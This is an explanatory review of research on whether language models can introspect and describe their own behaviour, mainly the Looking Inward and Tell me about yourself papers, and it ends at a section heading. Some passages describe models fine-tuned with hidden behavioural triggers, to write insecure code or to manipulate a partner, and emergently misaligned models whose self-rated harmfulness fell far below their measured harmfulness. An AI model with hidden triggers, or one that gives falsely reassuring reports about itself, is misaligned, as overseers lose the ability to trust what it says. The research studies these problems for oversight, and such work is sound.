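# Introspection and self-knowledge in language models: the research of Owain Evans's group

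## What counts as introspection in a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they readily answer questions about themselves, such as who made them, how they reached an answer, and what they would do if a user asked for something dangerous. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a model's statements about itself self-reports. Many self-reports are false. Even when one is true, it matters how the model produced it, because developers learn nothing new if the model is only repeating what its training text contains about language models.

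Owain Evans directs Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and works mainly on deception, situational awareness and what models unexpectedly learn from training data. In two papers, he and his collaborators studied whether a model knows things about its own behaviour and can state them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, and found that it does on simple tasks. *Tell me about yourself* (2025) concerns whether a model can describe a disposition it picked up in fine-tuning. If such reports were trustworthy, developers could, as Binder and colleagues put it on their conference slides, "just ask a model about its beliefs and goals".

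Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how the model responds. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes a prompt. In this literature, an "internal state" usually means a pattern of activations, though authors also use the phrase for settled dispositions.

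The group came to this question through three papers from 2024. One introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories that test a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. According to Comșa and Shanahan's summary, models scored above chance but far below human level.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". For ten rules, it classified more than 90 per cent of test inputs correctly, including trick inputs. When asked to state the rule, it failed in all 200 attempts, and after further fine-tuning on correct explanations it still scored zero on seven of the ten rules. GPT-4 scored 72 per cent when explaining the rules it classified best, but it had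 the labelled examples in its prompt. Anyone reading the same prompt could work out the rule, so that score may reflect skill at spotting patterns more than self-knowledge.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) had more success, though with facts about the world. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of noisy distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337", leaving out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of it. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no training example contained this information and the model wrote out no reasoning. Models fine-tuned only on individual coin flips could likewise state a coin's bias. When the researchers instead put up to 200 such examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both tasks. This suggests that the inference, known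 as out-of-context reasoning, happens during training and not when the model answers.

### Where a true self-report can come from

When a model outputs a true statement about itself, the simplest explanation is that its training data contained the statement or something close to it. Binder and colleagues give the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". This is true when GPT-4o outputs it, but GPT-4o probably does so because OpenAI put the information in the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

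A true self-report can also follow from the training data without appearing there. The inference is like the one in the City 50337 example, except that it is about the model itself. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of decisions that all favour the riskier gamble, and the model later describes itself as a risk-taker, it may have inferred this from the decisions, as any careful reader would.

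Then there are reports that depend on the model's own internal states. Ask a model for the second character of the word it would supply after "Near the summits of Mount". If the word would be "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Another model might go for "Everest", and the training text contains both, so what settles the matter is what this particular network does with this particular prompt. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model answers by self-simulation: it works out internally the word it would give, reads the second letter off it, and outputs only the letter. (Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, went at internal states more directly, by adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and asking whether it noticed.)

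The line between what can be inferred from a model's training data and what can be learned only from its internals is blurry, because the data and training procedure together produced the network and so in some sense determine everything it does. Binder and colleagues answer that the distinction still holds in practice. A frontier model's training data are so vast and varied that even someone with full access to them could hardly predict everything the model knows, and training a second such model to find out is rarely feasible.

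### The definition in *Looking Inward*

Binder and colleagues use "introspection" only for access to facts about oneself that "cannot be derived (logically or inductively) from their training data alone". Nobody can check that directly, so they add a criterion that compares two models. M1's access to a fact F counts as introspection if M1 reports F correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F. M2 must be stronger so that a general lack of ability can't explain its failure.

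A model can correctly predict its own behaviour without introspecting. If M1 is asked for the second digit of the answer it would give to 9 × 4, it will very likely answer 6. But any competent model would give the same digit, because the fact comes from multiplication and M1 is no better placed than other models to know it. The self-report therefore meets only the first half of the criterion.

The second half is meant to capture privileged access, a way of knowing facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues illustrate it with hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a physiological measurement.

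The criterion is weaker than the definition, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. M2's failure is evidence that F cannot be derived from M1's training data, but it is not proof, since a better M2 might have succeeded. In the experiments, M2 also never receives all of that training data. It receives many examples of M1's behaviour instead, which Binder and colleagues assume is roughly equivalent. That assumption is reasonable for practical purposes, but it means the experiments test only an approximation of the definition.

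Eric Schwitzgebel's entry *Introspection* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) gives three minimal conditions. Introspection yields knowledge of mental states, only of one's own mind, and only of what is going on now or was a moment ago. Many philosophers add that it must be direct, must detect a state that already exists, or must take some effort, but they disagree about all of these. Binder and colleagues argue that their definition is compatible with the minimal conditions. The second condition matches their M2 clause, but the other two fit less closely. The researchers study predictions of behaviour, which they call "closely grounded in mental facts" because the prompt fully determines what the model does, and they also count knowledge of lasting properties such as values. Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers today generally do not think people introspect their character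 traits in the way they introspect other mental states. A model that correctly described itself as a risk-taker would have self-knowledge on almost any view, but fewer views would count this as introspection.

### Looser and stricter definitions

Comșa and Shanahan propose a less demanding, "lightweight" account, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The account requires neither privileged access nor a comparison with a second model, M2. It still excludes many self-reports. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that Gemini was imitating how human writers talk about their work, and that its description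 had no relevant causal link to what had happened inside the network.

Their account has established precedents in psychology. On philosophers' self/other parity views, people know their own minds largely by the methods they use to understand everyone else. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings did not realise that its position on display had influenced them, and that people's explanations of their own behaviour closely resembled outside observers' guesses. If human self-knowledge often works this way, it seems harsh to require more of a machine. But a process that works the same way for oneself and others fails the condition that introspection reach only one's own mind, so a strict philosopher would say that parity accounts describe something other than introspection.

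Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a report can be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes without being introspective. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he correctly announces that he has a fever. His internal state caused his report, but nobody would call it introspection. They propose that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. They reason that introspection would be valuable because it lets developers do without an external evaluator, so there is no gain if an external evaluator does just as well with the same computation.

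On a strict reading, this standard also casts doubt on the result in *Looking Inward*. An outsider who wants the second letter of a model's completion can run the model on the sentence and read the letter, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict itself. Song and colleagues allow their third party to prompt the model, yet they cite the *Looking Inward* result as evidence of privileged self-access, and it is unclear how they would reconcile the two. Li is more explicit in *Introspective Interpretability*. She gives the outside model M1's inputs and outputs, along with equivalent resources for training and answering, so that M1 gets no credit for simulating itself and commenting on the result.

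Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that introspection requires privileged access, but they also require second-order representation, meaning an internal state that represents another internal state of the same model. They compare this to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. Every language model uses its activations, and Singh and colleagues ask whether it also represents them as its own states.

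They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation exceeds a threshold size. The rule could be highly reliable and would have a direct causal link to the altered state, but it would not monitor that state in the reflective sense. They judge self-simulation by the same standard. It satisfies privileged access, because an outsider cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt, but the model only reports a property of an ordinary computation and does not need to represent that computation.

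This notion is demanding, and Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for it. They suggest possible signs of it, such as the model using the supposed self-representation for other purposes, like hedging its answers. They also acknowledge that a model could more easily satisfy theories that treat self-knowledge as a kind of inference. A developer who only wants a warning that something is wrong might be content with the threshold rule.

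### A hard case: sampling temperature

The definitions come apart most clearly over a setting called sampling temperature. At each step the network gives every possible next token a score, and software then picks a token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores and on the temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*. A token that scores one point above its rival is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5, and about twice as likely at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text stranger and less predictable. The user or developer sets the temperature for each conversation, so the training data cannot contain it, and the network does not receive it as an input.

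Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and that reasoning led to the report. They offer the examples as illustrations and don't claim to show how often the model answers correctly.

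Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. They varied the temperature of four newer models from OpenAI and Google from 0 to 2, asked for "factual", "crazy" or plain sentences, and had the models judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real setting. When every model judged sentences by itself and by the others, it had no advantage on its own. Aoki and colleagues cite this as evidence that an outside model can infer the temperature, but that overstates the result, because accuracy was no better than chance whether models judged their own sentences or others'. The result shows that these models had no usable access to their temperature. It is weaker evidence that an outside model can match a good self-report, because there were no good self-reports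 to match. The instructions to be factual or crazy probably masked much of the temperature's effect, and Comșa and Shanahan had picked an older Gemini model because its outputs varied more with temperature.

Suppose, though, that the reports were fairly accurate and that another model reading the same sentence did equally well. Comșa and Shanahan would still call this introspection. Song and colleagues would not, because the other model can use the sentence just as well, as anyone can read the thermometer in their example. The reports would also fail the first condition of Singh and colleagues, because the evidence is in the visible text, and presumably the second, because a model can reason about a sentence without representing its own activations.

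A model could have one advantage over outsiders in judging its own sentences. It computed the scores from which the software drew each word, so it might detect that a word was improbable under those scores. If so, it should have been better than the other models at judging its own sentences, but in the experiment it was not.

The definition in *Looking Inward* does not settle whether the model's report of its temperature counts as introspection, because it leaves unclear whether "the same query" includes the sentence M1 wrote. If M2 receives only the question, the report might count, since the temperature of one conversation does not follow from training data alone and M2 would have nothing else to go on. If M2 may also read the sentence, the report does not count. Binder and colleagues avoid the problem in their own experiments by forbidding written-out reasoning, so M1 has to predict its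 behaviour without first producing any text that it or M2 could read.

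## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Binder and colleagues first gave a model thousands of short prompts at a temperature of zero, where the software picks the highest-scoring token, and recorded the answers as the model's object-level behaviour. They then turned each prompt into a hypothetical question about some property of the answer. For example, if the model had answered "Togo" to the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", the hypothetical question is what the second character of its response would be, and the correct answer is "o". Other questions were whether the number it would give is even or odd, whether its answer would be among certain options, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions.

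The questions concern a property of the model's response because a model could answer a plain "What would you say?" by ignoring everything before the embedded prompt and simply responding to it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with their correct answers. These questions came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries and colours, and choices about wealth and power. The test used six other datasets, including sequences of animals, story sentences and exam questions. The model had to answer immediately, because if it could reason in writing, it could write an answer such as "Togo" and copy the second letter. The baseline was always giving the most common answer for that type of question. If 80 per cent of a model's numbers are even, always answering "even" is right 80 per cent of the time, regardless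 of the prompt.

For comparison with M1, the model being predicted, the researchers fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same questions, with M1's answers marked as correct. Fine-tuning had already changed M1's behaviour a little, so they trained M2 on the changed behaviour, which should, if anything, help M2.

### The results for 2024 models

The models were those of 2023 and 2024, far weaker than today's. The figures are percentages of correct predictions on the held-out datasets.

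| Model predicted | By itself, before training | By itself, after training | By another trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4 | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 0.8 points below its own score |

Part of the rise from the first column to the second comes from models learning to answer, not from self-knowledge. Before fine-tuning, models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The comparison between the last two columns largely avoids this problem, because fine-tuned models nearly always answered. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did. GPT-3.5's lead was statistically significant but tiny, and it disappeared on the tasks used in training.

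The averages also cover very different questions. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its answer would be among certain options 92.3 per cent of the time, the second character of its answer 49.8 per cent of the time, and the third word 8.8 per cent of the time.

A further test measured calibration, meaning whether a model's predictions match how often it does each thing. Suppose a model, asked to name an animal with some randomness switched on, says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked for the second character of its answer, it should then say "a" 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent. The training data gave only the most likely answer for each prompt, not the proportions. Llama's average error on this task was 23.0 points untrained, 21.3 after training on GPT-4o's behaviour and 8.7 after training on its own. GPT-4o showed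 a similar advantage on all four properties tested, but on the questions about ethical choices Llama's error was higher after training on its own behaviour (25.3 points) than after training on GPT-4o's (19.5).

The researchers then changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. On held-out prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had memorised a description of itself during training would have kept predicting the old answers. Binder and colleagues reasonably call this indirect evidence, since no second model took the same test. Models also began to lose the ability to predict themselves when fine-tuned on more than 1,000 samples of new behaviour.

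Models could also predict themselves on only a limited range of tasks. In earlier experiments, most models failed to beat the baseline when predicting the name of a story's main character, the length of a reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They could not tell whether a user's stated opinion would sway them, or whether they would back down when asked "Are you sure?" After self-prediction training, GPT-4o still scored close to 50 per cent on detecting these biases and on judging whether its own answers were correct. Its overall score on the Situational Awareness Dataset went from 0.47 to 0.48, while a control model trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The exception was a subtask on predicting its own next tokens, which is nearly the same as the training task. Its score there rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

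### From the scores to introspection

The argument from these scores to introspection is that M1 predicts itself better than M2 predicts it, even though M2 had the same evidence about M1's behaviour and was capable enough to use it. The conclusion is that M1 must be drawing on something M2 lacks, namely access to itself.

The advantage in self-prediction is solid for three of the four models. It also holds in both directions, whereas a comparison in only one direction could reflect a difference in ability. GPT-4o is the stronger model overall, but it predicted Llama worse than Llama predicted itself.

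It is harder to tell whether the two models had the same evidence, because M1 might have picked up facts about its own habits before the experiment began. Binder and colleagues reply that untrained models did little better than the baseline, although the refusals make those scores hard to interpret. They also checked whether M2 needed more examples. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 samples, and tripling the number did not help.

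The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that M2 could use its training data on the other model's answers. The questions addressed M2 as "you" even though they were about another model. In one comparison, the researchers replaced "you" with "another model", but GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9 to 35.7 per cent, compared with 48.6 per cent for GPT-4 itself, so the wording was not the problem. The appendix to *Looking Inward* also scores every model's predictions against every model's behaviour. Oddly, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other's, even after training on the other's answers. GPT-4o's predictions matched Llama's behaviour 32 per cent of the time and its own 42 per cent, while Llama's matched GPT-4o's behaviour 37 per cent of the time and its own 45 per cent.

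Nobody had trained these models to predict themselves. Most likely, they learned to work out their own answer and read the property off it, without really learning the other model's habits. If so, M2 predicts M1's behaviour by working out what M2 itself would do. These numbers do not prove this, because some models may be easier to predict than others. But they suggest that M2's failure may be due more to what this kind of fine-tuning teaches than to limits on what could be inferred from M1's behaviour.

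### Is the hypothetical question just the original question reworded?

Soon after the paper appeared, some readers objected that the result was close to trivial. They argued that fine-tuning adds no self-knowledge and only teaches the model to ignore the confusing phrase "if you were asked". The model then answers the remaining question, "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?", as it would any other. On this view, it agrees with its own earlier answer more often than another model does because the same network is answering nearly the same question twice.

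Evans replied that untrained models do badly on the hypothetical questions, so the two forms are not interchangeable for them. This is a weak answer, because the objection already assumes that untrained models have trouble with the hypothetical wording. His co-author James Chua pointed out that the model can't just repeat its original answer, because it has to produce "o" where it earlier produced "Togo", without first writing down the country. He conceded that models also do this kind of multi-step reasoning about the outside world, as when they name a president's mother without first naming the president. But he argued that any capable model can work out who the president's mother was, while M2 could not work out M1's answers even after training on thousands of them.

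Felix Binder, the paper's joint first author, went further and accepted that the model might be doing what the critics described, but he argued that it could still learn something about itself that way. People can discover what they value by imagining themselves in a moral dilemma and noticing what they would do. Similarly, a model that works out its answer to a pricing question and recognises that answer as the wealth-seeking one learns something about its own dispositions.

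The critics' account is therefore nearly the same as self-simulation, and most of the evidence fits it. If a model predicts itself by running the embedded prompt internally, it should do worse on properties that come later in its answer, because it has to work out more text in a single pass. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61.6 per cent for the first word of its answer, 15.1 per cent for the second and 8.6 per cent for the third. Someone who knows that they hate slasher films can predict that they will give one a bad review without composing the review. A model that consulted a general picture of itself should likewise be able to predict a review's sentiment, but most models could not.

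Simulating its next word could also explain the calibration results, where the model has to know about answers it would give only some of the time. A network computes scores for "cat", "bear" and "bat" together before the software picks one, so a model simulating its next word can use all of these scores.

The remaining dispute is mainly over what to call this ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* classes it as self-modelling, in which a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions helps it predict itself, but explicit awareness of its own processing isn't required. Singh and colleagues apply a stricter standard, which self-simulation does not meet. They add that the ability came from fine-tuning, which may have given the models a mechanism for this one task. Binder thought that training draws out an ability already present. The early plateau gives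 some support for that view, as do the models that became good at predicting themselves while being trained to predict another model.

### Is a model simply most similar to itself?

The other main objection is that M1's advantage in predicting itself might come from similarity rather than privileged access. Models that resemble each other tend to give the same answers, so a model may predict another better the more alike they are, and no model is more like M1 than M1 itself. To show privileged access, an experiment would have to find that M1 predicts itself better than a near-identical model predicts it.

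Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built a test around this idea. They used 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, some of them versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, one grammatical and one not, they measured directly how much more probable each model found the first:

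$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also prompted each model with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and computed its preference between the possible replies, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they correlated A's prompted preferences with B's direct ones. If a model introspects, its prompted preferences should track its own probabilities better than its similarity to other models would predict.

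The researchers found no such effect. A's prompted judgements tracked B's probabilities somewhat better the more alike the two models were, with no extra gain when A and B were the same model. A model's judgements tracked the probabilities of its near-identical twin about as well as its own. The correlations were weak, never above 0.25, even though the models did well on grammar by both methods. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, including for nonsense sentences and random strings of words where no answer is correct.

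This result hardly conflicts with what Binder and colleagues found in models without special training, since those models were also poor at self-prediction. The tasks also differ. A model can judge well whether an English sentence is grammatical from what it learned about grammar in training, without using its own probabilities, whereas a hypothetical question about its next answer gives it a reason to work that answer out. Song and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may explain the different results, and that another setting might still reveal introspection.

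Their point about similarity is harder to answer. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and have different training data, and *Looking Inward* has no comparison designed to separate self-access from resemblance. The closest comparison is again in the appendix. The self-trained GPT-4o predicted itself with 50 per cent accuracy. A different copy of GPT-4o, trained on GPT-4's answers, predicted it with 41 per cent accuracy, and Llama, trained on GPT-4o's own answers, with 37 per cent. Similarity to GPT-4o apparently helped more than training on thousands of its answers, as we would expect if the similarity objection is right. The copy was still nine points less accurate than the original, but fine-tuning had made the two models less alike, so the gap could reflect either privileged access or just their remaining differences. A clean test would train a near-identical copy of M1 on M1's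 answers and check whether M1 still predicted itself better.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models on a harder question, whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on their own data and on each other's. The cross-trained models did as well as the self-trained ones, so there was no sign of privileged access. Both models are small, though, and GPT-3.5 had barely any advantage in the original experiment either. Self-simulation would also be difficult on this task, because the model would have to simulate its response to the edited prompt and compare it with what it had actually said.

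Some 2026 papers also report positive results, without any fine-tuning. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks for models such as GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. A model has to predict a given word of its own answer, predict which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning at length, identify which of several similar prompts produced a text it wrote, and guess a secret word from clues it generated itself. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which suggests that self-prediction doesn't require special training. The similarity objection still applies, because the comparison is with an average over other models and ignores how alike they are. The results therefore don't show whether a model has access to itself or just shares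 its own habits. The same limitation applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families do.

The ethical dilemmas are the most interesting part of the benchmark because they concern behaviour too long to simulate in one pass. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would conclude after careful reasoning, its prediction was closer to the eventual conclusion than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. This could be self-knowledge, or the mention of careful reasoning could make the model weigh the dilemma more carefully while predicting. Their analysis of the internals of another model, Qwen3-32B, points towards the second explanation. Asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and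 they conjecture that this led to a broader analysis of the problem.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with words drawn at random from a list of 50. Afterwards it was better at predicting its first word, although no training example had asked it to do that. This was not introspection under the definition in *Looking Inward*, because the model derived its predictions from the example responses in its training data.

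## Whether a model can describe what fine-tuning taught it

A model can work out its answer to one prompt and identify a property of that answer, but this is little help with a question like "Are you a risk-taker?", which is about how it would choose across many prompts. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest that this is because the network represents its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, but no single pass through the network contains its general tendency. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao, Evans and colleagues tested whether a model can nevertheless describe a tendency it acquired in fine-tuning when the prompt contains no examples of it. They call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

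Behavioural self-awareness is a form of out-of-context reasoning, like working out that City 50337 is Paris. The training examples imply the disposition, so a model could report it correctly without privileged access to its own states. The ability would still be notable, since GPT-3 could not state the classification rules it had learned.

### Gambles, a word game and insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on choices such as whether to take a smaller certain reward or gamble on a larger one. They trained one version of each model on examples that always chose the riskier option, and another on examples that always chose the safer one. None of the 500 generated questions mentions risk. When the researchers asked each GPT-4o version for one word describing its risk tolerance, the risk-seeking version answered "bold" 54 per cent of the time, and the risk-averse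 version answered "cautious" every time.

Another experiment used a word game called "Make Me Say", in which a manipulator tries to get an unsuspecting partner to say a secret word that the manipulator must not say first. A model fine-tuned to play the manipulator could later give information about its goal. In a separate experiment, a model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws described its code as insecure. Models that had learned to show a behaviour only under a certain condition sometimes indicated that such a condition existed but could not name it.

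In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three main experiments on open models. For the word game, they asked each model to define the word it was trained to make the user say, as a dictionary would, or to name a film with that word in its title. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models described themselves correctly in 100 per cent of answers about risk, 82 per cent about insecure code, and 72 and 68 per cent about the secret words "ring" and "spring".

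The finding about hidden conditions has held up less well. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. It learned the behaviour almost perfectly but did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger.

The wording of the question probably matters a great deal. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" mentions the one trait that fine-tuning changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to have quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context, and then asked more general questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. The models named the implanted behaviour less than 10 per cent of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 0.6-billion-parameter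 one. A developer looking for an unknown problem would also have to ask general questions, because they wouldn't know which trait to ask about.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models can detect this in themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then realigned them by training on correct answers or secure code.

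At each stage, they scored the models' responses to provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves. Some self-rating questions were indirect. For example, the models had to answer an unrelated question in one language if they were harmless and in another if they were harmful. Both scores below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes.

| Latest training data | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
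|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models' scores were close to zero. Across all 15 models, self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, so a model's self-rating helped indicate how harmful it was relative to the others. But after realignment on trivia, the self-ratings fell much further than the harmfulness did, mostly because of the two smaller models. Anyone relying on the self-ratings would have thought the problem nearly solved. The gap is hard to interpret exactly because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt, while the self-ratings were averages.

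The trivia results also have a simpler explanation. Before fine-tuning, "harmless" was the correct answer when the model was asked whether it was harmless or harmful. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly should now say "harmful", whatever it knows about itself, and training on correct answers should reverse this. This explanation fits the insecure-code models less well, and their self-ratings also rose, though by less. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that describing themselves as misaligned may be just another behaviour the models learned in training.

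### Whose trait is it?

A risk-seeking model that calls itself bold might call everybody bold. Betley and colleagues checked this by asking the model about other people, such as "my friend Lucy", and found that the trait also appeared in its descriptions of them. This weakens the claim that the model knows something about itself, because part of the effect is that fine-tuning made risk-taking a more likely answer about anyone.

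The leak nearly disappeared when the researchers added training examples about other personas, so models can learn to keep their own trait separate from other people's. But because the models needed training data that showed the difference, the distinction between self and others may also come from the examples rather than from any special access the model has to itself.

Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison with models that had no implanted disposition. They showed 12 models the exact test questions and asked them to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with it, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Most of what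 these models reported about themselves was apparently general knowledge about AI assistants. The result does not carry over directly to a disposition that fine-tuning has just made unusual, but it shows why the Lucy question is worth asking every time. It would be useful to know whether the misaligned GPT-4.1 models would also have rated their users as harmful.

### A single added vector

Wang and colleagues examined what fine-tuning on risky choices had changed inside the network. They used a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. An adapter can alter the activations differently for every token, but this one added vectors that all lay along almost the same line, both on the training questions and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

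They then discarded the adapter and trained one fixed vector from scratch, adding it to the activations in a single layer just before the model answered. The model with the vector identified itself as risky or safe at least as well as the fine-tuned model had. They could also look up which tokens a vector favours. For a vector they extracted from a safety-trained adapter, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to safety.

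They hypothesize that the original model already has a representation of risk, which many parts of the network use. Training would only need to strengthen it to change both the model's choices and its answers about itself.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that the same method worked in the other two experiments. Models with a single trained vector answered correctly 87 per cent of the time about insecure code, and 66 and 61 per cent of the time about the two secret words. These results matched or slightly beat those of the small adapters used for comparison. The researchers also checked whether the vectors for risk and insecure code were similar, as they might be if both activated some general capacity for self-knowledge, but the two pointed in unrelated directions. Adding the risk vector to a model produced correct reports about insecure code only about a fifth of the time, and removing the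 part of the risk vector that it shared with the code vector barely changed the reports about risk. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts, without any unified self-awareness.

### Explaining self-knowledge or explaining it away

*Tell me about yourself* leaves open whether the model introspects when it answers or its behaviour and its report are "two different effects of the same training data". Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the second possibility causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention produces both a new internal state and an accurate report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. For example, a few drinks might make someone bet more and also call himself fearless. His description is true, but he didn't reach it by noticing how he bets.

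The single vector seems to be an example of this. If it makes everything related to risk more prominent, it will push the model towards choosing gambles and describing itself as "bold". It would presumably also push the model towards calling Lucy bold, which fits the leak. Adding the vector and asking the model about Lucy would test this.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, taking it as a sign that awareness of a learned tendency comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Presumably, the reasoning is that the vector is an internal state, nothing else about the model has changed, and the model's report results from the vector.

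The two sides disagree mainly about which state the model's self-report should describe. If it is the heightened activity of the risk concept, the self-report does depend on that state, and this would probably count as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition. If it is the tendency to choose gambles, the vector causes the self-report and the choices separately, so the model would call itself bold even if something else stopped it from gambling. The second reading seems better to me because the model was asked how it behaves.

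The mechanism matters in practice because a model that has only learned to say "I am risk-seeking" may keep saying so in unfamiliar situations where it is no longer true. Morris and Plunkett argue that a self-report is more likely to stay accurate in those situations if it depends on the state it describes.

Vectors can also help in a way that is harder to dismiss. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make each copy state its own. When copies of a 14-billion-parameter model had behaviours that were not in the adapter's training, their reports were correct 77 per cent of the time. Even a single vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Because this vector is the same whatever the behaviour, the content of the report has to come from the fine-tuned copy. However, the adapter often makes models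 report behaviours from its training that they do not have, and Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense.

### Preferences assigned at random

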